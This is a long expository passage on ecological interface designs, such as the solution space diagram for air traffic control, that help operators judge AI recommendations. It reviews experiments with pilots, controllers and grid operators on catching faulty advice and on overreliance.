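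Seen from B, aircraft A is approaching from the south-west at about 636 knots. A will enter the circle if its relative velocity points anywhere into it. Two lines drawn from A that just touch the sides of the circle mark the limits, and the cone between them contains all the conflicting relative velocities. Each line meets the circle's radius at a right angle, so if $d$ is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, the cone's half-angle is

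$$\alpha=\arcsin\left(\frac{5}{d}\right).$$

This comes to about 14.5 degrees at 20 miles and 7.2 degrees at 40. In the example, the conflicting relative velocities point between 37.8 and 52.2 degrees east of north.

A controller can't use this cone directly, because an instruction to A specifies A's own heading and speed, not its velocity relative to B. Since $\vec v_A=\vec v_{\text{rel}}+\vec v_B$, shifting the cone by B's velocity converts it from relative velocities to A's own velocities. Van Paassen and colleagues describe this step as their breakthrough. The shifted cone is the conflict zone. An arrow drawn from A represents its heading and speed, and A is in conflict with B whenever the tip of the arrow lies inside this zone.

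Finally, the diagram keeps only the part of the zone that A can reach. Two circles around A mark its lowest and highest speeds, and the ring between them contains every speed it can fly. Suppose A can fly at 400 to 480 knots. To avoid B without turning, it would have to slow to below about 349 knots or speed up to above about 580. Both speeds fall outside the ring, so the controller can see at once that changing speed alone will not work. At 450 knots, A needs to turn at least 14.4 degrees to the left or right.

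Each nearby aircraft adds its own zone. The Delft researchers later found that roboticists had developed similar constructions, and that the Battenberg course indicator, a mechanical instrument for manoeuvring ships near each other, had used the principle since 1892.

### Testing a recommended heading

To test a recommendation, the controller looks at where it would put the tip of A's arrow. If the AI suggests turning 10 degrees right at the present speed, the tip stays inside B's zone and the aircraft would pass about 3.5 miles apart, so the advice is wrong.

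If the AI suggests slowing to 400 knots as well as making the same turn, the tip moves just outside the zone. This advice would have looked wrong on some earlier displays for pilots, which marked the headings that were unsafe at the current speed and the speeds that were unsafe on the current heading. Those markings would have been accurate, since turning 10 degrees right is unsafe at 450 knots and slowing to 400 is unsafe on the current heading, but doing both keeps A 5.4 miles from B. Mulder and colleagues report that the best solution often appeared inside the forbidden bands on these displays, which confused pilots and reduced their confidence in the system.

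A third aircraft, C, is also 40 miles away, 20 degrees to the right of A's course, and is flying at 450 knots towards A's present position. If A keeps flying north, C will miss it by almost 7 miles. A 20-degree right turn would take A safely past B but put it on a head-on course with C. The calculated closest distances, in nautical miles, are as follows.

| Instruction to A | Closest distance to B | Closest distance to C |
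|---|---|---|
| Keep the present course | 0 | 6.9 |
| 10° right | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10° right and slow to 400 knots | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 20° right | 6.9 | 0 |
| 35° right | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| 15° left | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| 20° left | 6.9 | 13.7 |

The controller doesn't have to calculate any of this, because the arrow's tip is inside a zone whenever either distance is below five miles. Controllers often cause a new conflict when they solve another. Mulder and colleagues cite an analysis in which close to half of all short-term conflict alerts resulted from controllers' responses to earlier alerts.

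The last three instructions in the table are all safe, and the diagram does not show which is best. According to Borst and colleagues, a productive instruction steers the aircraft into the safe area nearest its destination, while an efficient one changes heading and speed as little as possible and adds few extra miles. Turning 15 degrees left is the smallest change, but it leaves a margin of only 0.2 miles over the minimum, compared with almost 2 miles for turning 20 degrees left. If A's destination lies to the north-east, the controller might prefer a right turn.

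So a controller can prefer a different heading from the one an AI system recommends without either choice being a mistake. The diagram is better for spotting unsafe advice than for deciding which safe advice is best.

It also depends on simplifying assumptions. The calculations above treat the turn as instantaneous, as early versions of the pilots' display did. Van Paassen and colleagues found that if a pilot chose a heading just outside a zone on those versions, the aircraft could still be in conflict by the time it finished turning. Later versions allow for the turn, which they calculate as if the pilot or autopilot banks the aircraft at the usual 25 to 30 degrees. The zones are also drawn as if the other aircraft will hold their course and speed.

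The diagram is meant for decisions over the next few minutes. For longer-term planning, the Delft researchers designed a different display, which shows where controllers can add a waypoint so that the aircraft avoids other traffic and still reaches the end of the sector at the planned time.

### Linking each zone to its aircraft

A controller who sees that a heading is blocked may want to know which aircraft is blocking it, and can work this out from the shape of the zone. The zone opens roughly towards the other aircraft, and is wider the closer that aircraft is. A line from A to the zone's pointed end gives the other aircraft's heading and speed, because the construction shifted the cone by that velocity. B's zone, for instance, has its point 450 knots west of A on the diagram and opens towards the north-east, so B is roughly north-east of A and flying west at 450 knots.

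With two aircraft nearby, it is easy to work out which one causes which zone, but with ten the zones overlap. Borst and colleagues therefore added explicit links. Clicking on a zone highlights the aircraft that causes it, and moving the cursor over an aircraft highlights its zone. These means-ends links connect the principle of separation to the particular aircraft involved. In a simulation with complex traffic, they helped people diagnose faulty position data.

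Earlier research on power plants had suggested that such connections matter more for explaining a fault than for noticing it. Catherine Burns compared displays that separated related information with displays that combined it. People noticed sensor failures fastest with a less integrated display, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one, even though it contained no additional data.

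### How a wrong position creates a false safe area

Borst and colleagues were interested in these links partly because the diagram needs more data than radar provides. They envisaged getting the extra data from ADS-B, a system through which each aircraft broadcasts its own position, speed and other details. Studies published between 2006 and 2013 had found that the broadcast positions could differ from radar by up to 7.5 nautical miles, often because delayed or missed updates made an aircraft appear behind its true position.

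Suppose B's reported position is 7.5 miles behind its real one, which places it too far east. On the diagram, B's zone would then block headings from about 1 to 26 degrees to the right of A's present course. The headings that are actually unsafe run from 14 degrees left to 14 degrees right. Headings from 14 degrees left to almost 1 degree right would look safe when they aren't, including A's present course, which leads straight to a collision.

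An AI system using the same reports might detect no conflict, or it might suggest turning 5 degrees left to gain room, after which A would pass only 1.7 miles from B. The diagram would appear to confirm the advice.

Radar can reveal the error because, on Borst and colleagues' screen, the aircraft symbols come from radar and the conflict zones from ADS-B. B's symbol is 45 degrees to the right of A's course, but its zone opens at about 52 degrees. A controller who matches the zone to the symbol and knows that the two should line up may notice the difference. If the symbols also came from ADS-B, the two would line up despite the error.

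The mismatch is harder to see when the aircraft are farther apart. If they are $d$ miles apart and B's path is at right angles to the line between them, an error of 7.5 miles turns the zone by $\arctan(7.5/d)$, which is about 21 degrees at 20 miles and 11 degrees at 40. Borst and colleagues judged that nobody would notice the mismatch by eye beyond about 50 miles. Controllers usually look about five minutes ahead, or some 40 miles at cruising speed, so many of the conflicts they deal with are close enough for the mismatch to be visible, at least in light traffic. If B is flying straight towards A, the error doesn't turn the zone but makes it a little narrower or wider.

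### What the method demands

The analysis behind this simple-looking diagram took several years. Designers of an ecological display for a power station can start from the laws of conservation of mass and energy. The Delft researchers knew the physics of flying a single aircraft, but they had no existing theory of how to keep several apart. They ran many computer simulations of approaching aircraft before settling on relative motion as the key. They also learned from the simulations that safety was not enough as a goal, because some safe manoeuvres turned an aircraft by more than 90 degrees or took a very long time to resolve the conflict.

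Even with a good hierarchy, designers still have to decide what to draw. Mulder and colleagues write that this step has no recipe and usually takes several rounds of building and testing. The choice of variables can make a relation obvious or hide it. For example, the trade between an aircraft's height and speed is easier to see if a display converts both into energy.

People have to learn to read the resulting display. Mulder and colleagues describe ecological interfaces as made by experts for experts, and reject the idea that they quickly turn novices into experts. When Borst and colleagues tested the diagram, they recruited people who already knew how it worked and still gave them ten training runs. A controller who doesn't understand why a zone opens towards its aircraft will see the triangles but won't notice when one is misplaced.

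Missing constraints are a more serious problem. Designers can only draw the constraints they know about, and some variables may be impossible to measure. A region that looks clear might then be unsafe because of something the display leaves out, such as a storm. Vicente and Rasmussen review evidence that people tend to forget what a diagram omits. In one experiment on management decisions, people who received a deliberately incomplete decision tree did worse than people who received no diagram, because they treated the tree as complete. In another, people estimated the chances of different faults from a diagram that left out some causes, and even technical experts gave too little weight to the missing ones.

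If the AI also leaves out the storm, the open space on the diagram seems to support its advice. A controller with an ordinary radar screen would get less help with the traffic but might be more inclined to ask what else could go wrong.

It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond physical systems. Vicente and Rasmussen thought it could, in principle, handle any constraint that designers could describe, including laws and company policies. The solution space diagram already combines one such rule, the five-mile minimum, with the geometry that determines whether aircraft will break it. But that rule is precise and applies to every pair of aircraft. In child welfare, no known law connects the facts in a family's file to what will happen to a child. Designers could show screeners the legal grounds for an investigation, but a zone marked "unsafe" would be a prediction that screeners would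 also have to check.

### Power grids and railways

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include grid operators in France and the Netherlands and the national railways of Germany and Switzerland. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) recommends ecological interface design for all three fields. It proposes combining this approach with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines divide up an activity over time. Ecological interface design would help designers decide what to show and in what form, and the framework would help them decide when.

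Power grids suit the approach well because much of the operators' work depends on physical limits. Each line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and operators must also keep the voltage within bounds. They usually plan for the loss of any single component, so a grid that is working normally may already be too close to a limit to withstand such a loss. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers search for solutions largely by hand, relying on experience and testing their ideas in simulations.

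The same article describes a constraint that would be easy to draw. The latest time to decide is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes and the AI recommends changing a power station's output, which takes 12 minutes. The operator then has 8 minutes to decide. If the AI recommends an action that takes 25 minutes, a timeline would show that it would take effect too late, however good the AI's reasons for it.

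Railways also have physical limits, since two trains can't occupy the same stretch of track, but many of the difficult decisions concern priorities. A dispatcher might hold a freight train to let a late express through, and the delay can spread across the network. Mussi and colleagues write that ecological displays should cover intentional constraints as well as physical ones, which for railways would include such priorities. They also expect dispatchers to judge the AI's new schedules using information the AI lacks. Drawing a track conflict is much easier than drawing a reason to favour one train over another, and the article contains no tested design for either.

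The project's plans combine domain displays with model explanations. AI4REALNET's *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* lists ecological interface design among its methods and also proposes adding feature attributions, like those in a SHAP chart, to an interactive picture of the power grid. Operators would then see the grid's actual lines and power flows in the same picture as marks that describe the AI's reasoning. Unless the two look clearly different, an operator could mistake a line that influenced the AI's advice for one that is close to its limit. The document also notes that a network diagram suits railways as well as power grids but is harder to apply to air traffic.

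By September 2025 the project had built a shared tool that shows AI recommendations with visualisations of the situation, and demonstrated it for all three fields. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on the European Commission's research website, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience. It doesn't mention ecological interface design or give results on whether operators catch wrong recommendations.

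Some grid operators already use AI advice in another form. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives control-room staff several possible actions with evidence for and against each. Viebahn (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid operator's control room and reports a user-experience evaluation. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* argues that current tools still give operators context and recommendations without any real exchange. Its design guidelines vary with the time available, because an operator planning for tomorrow has more time to explore alternatives than one facing an overload.

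## Air traffic control experiments with correct and faulty advice

A misplaced zone on the solution space diagram can make a dangerous heading look safe. Critics of ecological interfaces have long worried about this kind of failure, and Borst and colleagues describe two opposite predictions about it. One is that an ecological display makes the state of the work so easy to see that people may mistake the display for reality and keep trusting it after a sensor fails. The other is that a bad reading should stand out, because the display also shows how the readings ought to relate to each other and a bad one breaks that relation.

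Some control engineers would rather leave the problem to software that compares sensor readings with a mathematical model of the system. Borst and colleagues respond that such a model works well only for faults its designers expected.

### Earlier tests in process control

The first evidence came from simulated industrial plants. Reising and Sanderson (2004) compared an ecological display of a pasteurising plant with a conventional diagram of its pipes and instruments. They tested each display with a full set of sensors and with a minimal one. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set, and the effect of the display depended on which sensors were available.

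Ham and Yoon (2001) compared three ecological displays of the cooling system in a nuclear power plant. People performed significantly better with the display that showed how the plant's physical principles connect to the processes that put them into effect. Burns (2000) also compared ecological displays with each other, in a power-station study, and found that the best display for noticing a fault was not the best for explaining it.

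These results mostly favour the optimistic prediction, but the participants were running a plant by hand, without advice. Someone who only supervises an automated system has less reason to study the readings, and having to respond to a recommendation is a distraction. Air traffic also changes much faster than most industrial processes. Borst and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to test whether an ecological display still helps people spot a fault under these conditions.

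### One aircraft in the wrong place

Sixteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology took part. They knew the solution space diagram from courses and earlier experiments, but none had worked as a controller. Each watched a simulated sector with about 11 aircraft, all at the same altitude. Occasionally, a window displayed a recommended instruction that would resolve a conflict or send an aircraft towards its exit point. The participant had 30 seconds to inspect the recommendation, rate it from 0 to 100, and accept or reject it. If the participant did nothing, the system carried out the instruction.

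The researchers scripted all the recommendations so that every participant received the same ones at the same moments, but told them that a computer was generating the advice.

All participants had the diagram, and eight also had the explicit links between conflict zones and aircraft. The experiment therefore compared two versions of a domain display and can't show how participants would have done without the diagram.

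Each participant completed four measured runs, two with simple traffic and two with complex traffic, where routes crossed all over the sector. One run of each kind contained a fault. Each run included four recommendations and lasted just over three minutes, with the simulation running at three times normal speed. In the fault runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

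Software could have caught this error by comparing the two positions, so the fault is best seen as a stand-in for errors that nobody has thought to check for. The researchers mixed in three runs without recommendations to make faults seem less frequent, but 6 of the 16 recommendations each participant received were still wrong. Participants had also seen two faults in training and knew that more might follow. Controllers who meet a wrong recommendation once a month would probably be less alert.

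### Better diagnosis without more rejections

Participants thought aloud as they worked. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the person identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its broadcast position lagged behind the radar. The table compares the groups with and without links in the fault runs.

| Measure | Simple traffic | Complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis of the fault | No significant difference | Better with links (p = 0.046) |
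| Wrong recommendations rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time taken to respond | Longer with links (p = 0.046) | No significant difference |
| Number of diagrams opened | More with links (p = 0.035) | No significant difference |

A p-value of 0.046 from 16 people is modest evidence, because a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 22 experiments even if the links had no effect. None of the three significant results in the table would remain significant after the usual correction for testing several conditions at once. However, the diagnosis result agrees with Ham and Yoon's, and it appeared where Borst and colleagues had expected the links to matter most, in traffic with many overlapping zones.

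People took more time and used more diagrams with the links, although the researchers had predicted that links would make the search more efficient. The links seem to have encouraged people to look at more aircraft.

Both groups accepted most of the correct advice and much of the wrong advice. The group with links rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant and a few people strongly influenced it. One person in the group without links and two in the group with links rejected all or nearly all the wrong advice, while one person in each group rejected none.

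The two successful people with links were also among only three participants who worked out the quickest way to use the links, which was to click on the zones nearest the recommended heading and then point at the few aircraft that remained. Most of the others relied more on pointing at aircraft, which took more effort in scattered traffic. The researchers had not taught the quicker method because they wanted to avoid influencing the results. Two people are too few to show that the method works, but it would be easy to teach it to half the participants in a new experiment and see whether they reject more wrong advice.

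Some participants noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it. They thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side, which would make its zone too wide or too narrow. If so, the recommendation was safe but left too much or too little room, so they accepted it and then adjusted the heading. The real error remained, and they had to intervene again moments later. In data-frame theory terms, they had found a frame that accounted for the odd zone and stopped searching too soon.

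Participants also gave lower ratings to the recommendations in fault runs (p = 0.019), which suggests that they had some sense of the problem. In simple traffic, the group with links gave lower ratings with or without a fault. The links seem to have made that group more critical of the advice in general, but no better at picking out wrong advice.

### Why people pressed "accept"

Participants could steer an aircraft only after a recommendation had arrived for it. They gained control whether they accepted the recommendation, rejected it or let it expire. Ten of the sixteen, including most of the group with links, took advantage of this. They opened all the diagrams as soon as a run began, looked for future conflicts and planned their own solutions. When a recommendation arrived, they pressed a button mainly to gain control of the aircraft, then steered it as they liked. They often pressed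 "accept", perhaps because it was above "reject" on the screen.

As a result, the number of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of overreliance. A participant who accepted a wrong heading and replaced it a few seconds later would count as having followed bad advice, and so would one who believed the recommendation and let the aircraft fly into a conflict. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to record where the aircraft finally went and how close it came to the others. They counted participants' commands, but losses of separation were not among their main measures.

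The command counts show how much participants wanted to intervene. In runs without a fault, where all the advice was correct, they gave about 55% more commands than necessary. In runs with a fault, they gave about 20% more, but those runs required three times as many commands. Two participants gave almost twice the necessary number because they kept trying to improve their solutions.

The links may have added to this. Some participants with links could see that turning a different aircraft would solve a conflict more neatly, but the simulator did not let them control that aircraft. Instead, they temporarily steered the aircraft they did control into the conflict zones of distant traffic and resolved the new conflict later.

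### Good reasons and bad reasons to refuse

Borst and colleagues concluded that ecological displays pose a dilemma. People need to see the limits of a situation to judge whether advice is sound. But the same display also shows them every other workable solution, which makes them more likely to disagree with sound advice.

Whether this is a problem depends on what people do after they disagree. In the earlier example with aircraft A, B and C, suppose the AI recommends turning A 15 degrees left. A controller who turns it 20 degrees left instead gets a wider margin but a slightly bigger detour. This is a legitimate preference, and it might be the better choice on a windy day or with a crew that responds slowly. A controller who turns A 20 degrees right makes a harmful refusal, because A then flies head-on towards C. An experimenter who counts only rejections would score the two controllers the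 same.

Rejecting advice can also do harm when the controller's own solution is just as good, if another conflict develops during the half minute spent finding it. CORDIS's official summary of the MAHALO project, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, notes that advice can add to a controller's workload, because the controller has to read the system's solution and compare it with their own as well as devise one.

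The same summary argues that transparency should make people accept more good advice and less bad advice. A fall in the overall acceptance rate could therefore be a success or a failure, depending on which recommendations people stopped accepting. Borst and colleagues' experiment doesn't clearly show which it was, because so many people used the buttons for other purposes.

### Making advice resemble the controller's own decisions

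One way to reduce disagreement is to have the AI recommend what the controller would have done anyway. MAHALO's predecessor, MUFASA, tested this idea on 16 controllers by disguising their own earlier solutions as computer advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice that did not match their style.

MAHALO set out to compare this approach with transparency. Westin, Borst and colleagues presented the main results in 2022 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They tested 34 professional controllers and had usable data from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other project publications give the total as 35 or 36. The Italian group averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish group about 16.

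Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a heading change whenever two aircraft were in conflict. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice came from a system designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible, without using controllers' past decisions.

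The controllers also saw the advice in three ways: as a line showing the recommended heading, as the line with the solution space diagram, or as the line with both the diagram and text giving the intended distance between the aircraft. Linköping University, where part of the team worked, calls these conditions control, domain transparency and solution transparency. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of a domain display, which Borst and colleagues' 2017 experiment did not isolate.

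Each controller worked through two conflicts in all nine combinations of advice and display. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

The display had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, workload and self-rated understanding. The non-significant trends were mostly in the unexpected direction, with controllers responding less favourably when they had more information.

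The diagram had little chance to help in this experiment, because none of the advice was deliberately wrong and each recommendation concerned just two aircraft, in a conflict the controller had already met in the earlier session. When Swedish controllers saw personal advice with only the line, the middle half of their ratings for "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" were already between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Experts could apparently understand the reason for a sensible turn in a familiar conflict without a diagram.

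The type of advice mattered more, but not in a consistent way. The table shows which advice the controllers agreed with most.

| Location and conflict | Highest agreement | Separation that the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, aircraft crossing at 68° | Optimised | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, aircraft crossing at 134° | Varied with the display | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, aircraft crossing at 68° | Personal and optimised | 10.7 miles |
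| Sweden, aircraft crossing at 134° | Personal and group | 10.5 miles |

The personal advice did not always closely match how the controller solved conflicts. Westin and colleagues had planned to train a neural network on each controller's decisions, but six attempts at each conflict gave them too little data. They looked for patterns in each controller's choices instead, but most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. In Italy's first conflict, with only the line on screen, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice.

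The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and involved a small turn that left 6 to 8 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it came later and left more than 10 miles, twice the legal minimum. So the results are not a clean comparison of personal and optimised advice.

### What controllers did with the extra information

Westin and colleagues split the controllers according to how much separation they usually left. Those who usually left about as much as the optimised advice did tended to respond to it more favourably. In Italy's second conflict, with the diagram and text on screen, the median controller in this group did not change the planned separation, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden's second conflict, the median changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles, and both groups tended to bring the aircraft closer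 together than the advice planned.

This may explain the lukewarm response to transparency. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles between aircraft may accept a recommended heading when it is shown only as a line. If the text then gives the target as 10.5 miles, the controller can see that the advice is more cautious than necessary and turn the aircraft less. The aircraft still pass safely, and the one that turns will probably fly a shorter route. Acceptance therefore falls even though the decision may well be better. None of the study's seven measures recorded the extra distance flown, so how often this happened is unknown.

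The explanation is also tentative because the researchers formed the groups after the experiment, with only seven or nine controllers in each, and most comparisons between them were not significant. One significant result was the opposite of what the explanation predicts. In Italy's first conflict, with just the line, the controllers whose habits were further from the optimised advice agreed with it more.

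### The risk in familiar advice

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) concluded in a later paper of design guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, that personalised advice with little transparency had the greatest benefits. They wrote that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing.

A controller cannot know whether the system is right without some means of checking. An experiment that includes only correct advice can show that controllers are comfortable with less information, but not that they can work safely with it.

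Personalised advice could even make errors harder to catch. Suppose a controller nearly always turns an aircraft to the right so that it passes behind the other one, and the AI has learned to do the same. Then a third aircraft makes that turn unsafe, the controller overlooks it, and the AI recommends turning right. Because the AI is repeating the controller's own habit, a controller who treats its agreement as independent evidence is double-counting, as in Amin and colleagues' model.

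Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that an AI system look for the best solution rather than simply imitate controllers, take account of the controller's preferences where it can, and explain any departure from them. This would help with ordinary disagreements, but no explanation would appear when the controller and the AI were making the same mistake. An always-available domain display would still show the third aircraft's zone across the planned heading, if the position data were right.

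MAHALO's group advice came from a neural network trained on images of the solution space diagram, each labelled with the turn a controller had chosen. If an aircraft had broadcast a false position, the error would have distorted both the network's input and the diagram on the controller's screen.

Advice can also narrow the solutions people consider. MAHALO's system always recommended a single turn by one aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. According to the project's summary, a recommendation gives controllers a reference point that can influence their judgement even when they later change it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before controllers decide, which would avoid some disagreements but might strengthen this influence.

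CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen on accepting every solution without inspecting it first. They also liked being able to tweak or replace its advice. Cocchioni and colleagues think this freedom is worth having even if controllers sometimes make an optimal solution slightly worse.

### Adding the algorithm's own limits

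A domain display may show a controller that a good route is open while the AI recommends a different one. The controller then has to decide whether the AI has information the controller lacks or failed to consider the better route. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) tested a display that addresses this question.

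Berning started from the Delft researchers' waypoint display for longer-term planning. The experiment used an algorithm that divides the airspace into a grid and searches it for a suitable waypoint. The algorithm works out which cells the aircraft can reach at certain times, given a maximum turn, and discards any that lead to a conflict or too long a delay. It then chooses from the remaining cells based on either the shortest path or the widest separation from obstacles.

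Berning drew these steps over the domain display in three stages. In one order, people first saw the workable cells, shaded by the algorithm's rating of them, then the cells it had ruled out, and finally the grid and turning limits used in the search. The other order showed the same stages in reverse.

Ten students and staff answered questions about frozen traffic scenes, first with just the domain display and the recommended route, then again after each stage. From the start, everybody could say where the route was going or how it would get there. As extra layers appeared, participants became significantly better at identifying the algorithm's strategy, why it had not considered a particular point, and which settings would have to change for it to accept another. Their confidence rose along with their accuracy. Starting with the workable cells helped people identify the strategy sooner,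 while starting with the grid helped them predict the effect of different settings.

In one scene, the algorithm required more separation than usual. The domain display could show that a point was safe by the ordinary standard, but people needed the extra layers to see why the algorithm had rejected it. A controller who sees both can conclude that the shorter route is available and that the algorithm rejected it because of a setting, not because of unseen traffic.

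The improvement in people's answers with the layers is less surprising because the layers showed exactly what the questions were about. Participants also always moved from less information to more and could revise their answers along the way, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time and practice. The domain display was on throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence about the display's effect. The experiment also did not test how well participants understood the traffic. Berning observed that participants concentrated on the algorithm and did not consider the situation as a whole.

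Working controllers may not need this much detail either. Berning questioned whether controllers have to predict an algorithm's settings to work well with it, and several participants thought the full display could be overwhelming. Most said they would prefer to start with the workable cells in operational use.

In Zou and Borst's 2025 survey, both controllers and drone experts generally preferred information about what the system was doing over information about its internal mechanism in normal operations. They considered transparency most important when the automation failed. Controllers in ARTIMATION, another European project, preferred to see only the proposed solution. In both cases, participants gave opinions about what to display but did not have to catch a wrong recommendation with the display they chose.

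Keeping the extra information hidden until something fails would reduce clutter, but it assumes that someone will notice the failure. In Borst and colleagues' fault runs, the recommendations appeared in the usual window and looked like any others. The only visible sign of the fault was a conflict zone that did not quite point at its aircraft, and a controller with the diagram switched off would not have seen it.

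## Showing pilots the situation before a recommendation

Many people in Borst and colleagues' 2017 experiment had already used the traffic diagrams to make their own plans before a recommendation arrived. Someone who opens a diagram only after seeing the recommendation has the same information but starts from the machine's answer.

*Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) distinguishes forward reasoning, in which a person works from the facts of the situation towards a decision, from backward reasoning, in which the person starts from a recommendation and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann argue that backward reasoning wastes effort because the person has to repeat a decision the system has already made.

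A pilot bound for Hamburg who reasons forward might list the airports within reach, compare them, and consider how the closure affects other flights. A pilot who starts from the recommendation to divert to Hanover is more likely to look for problems with Hanover. The display shows none in its runway, weather and fuel columns, but it has no column for traffic.

The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' formula gets the same value from the advice and the display whichever comes first. If order matters to real people, it is because they stop searching at some point, and what they see first affects where they look and when they stop.

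### Planning routes around storms

Researchers were studying this problem in flight planning in the early 1990s. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. All the pilots had the same computer map with current and forecast storms, but they had different planning tools:

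- Ten pilots sketched every route themselves, clicking from one navigation point to the next, while the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- Ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- Ten had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case opened.

One weakness of the program was that it treated the weather forecast as certain. On a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, its automatic suggestion passed between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose this route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between the first and last groups would still occur about 15% of the time.

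Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They don't seem to have considered how uncertain the weather was around the computer's route. So they did check the suggestion against an alternative, but they judged the alternative more strictly.

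An earlier case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, suggests how sketching changed what pilots thought about. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get suggestions took the computer's route, but only two of the ten sketchers did, and six sketchers stayed further from the storm. To choose the next leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where the shorter route turned close to the forecast storm, which prompted them to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others viewed the complete route on the national map and thought it looked fine. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because designers can't tell from it what to change.

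Reasoning forward by sketching can also go wrong. In another case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than going north. Three sketchers had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. The sketcher who chose the dangerous route on that flight found it without help, by picking one leg at a time and never comparing whole routes.

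The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded from both groups that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. If so, showing the facts next to the advice is not always enough, because the advice may already have affected how people read the facts.

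Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the planner would have to study the weather to choose between them. They also warned that people might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

### Four displays for a diversion

Zhang and colleagues more directly tested the order in which pilots see the situation and the recommendation in the experiment that included the Hamburg flight. The idea for their new display came from an earlier study with pilots, which Zhang, Storath and colleagues described in *Resilience Through Appropriation*. Even during normal flight, pilots keep track of the airports around them and maintain a plan B for landing, so the researchers designed a display to support that habit.

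The 2024 experiment involved 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and half had at least 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet alongside and used one of four displays, with eight pilots per display.

| Display | During normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Not available | Map, airport table and details of a selected airport, without highlights or recommendations |
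| Recommendations | Not available | The same, with up to three recommended airports, the table ranked by the program's score, and yellow and red highlights |
| Continuous hints | Map and table, with highlights for conditions that would matter in most diversions | The same, with highlights adjusted to the emergency and no recommendations |
| Both | As for continuous hints | As for recommendations |

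The "recommendations" and "both" displays look the same after the emergency, so comparing those groups tests whether seeing the situation first helps. The plain table differs from the recommendations display in several ways, including the ranking and the colours. Every group had the airport table, so the experiment compares a domain display alone with the same display plus different kinds of AI support. It can't show how pilots would have done without the table.

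### Three emergencies

The 32 pilots all faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva for London. The program recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good option that the researchers had chosen to earn the pilots' trust. Thirty pilots went there.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the program recommended Casablanca. Four pilots in a preliminary discussion had preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance. But the advice turned out to match the pilots' own judgement. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the plain table. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

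That left the Hamburg closure as the only real test of overreliance. The program recommended Hanover without accounting for the other aircraft diverting from Hamburg. The researchers gave Berlin and other airports along the route slightly worse weather to make Hanover look attractive. Pilots who asked what the airline wanted learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Those who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was already running out of room, as air traffic control would have told them. The researchers therefore tested whether pilots would think of traffic at all, without asking them to estimate how bad it was.

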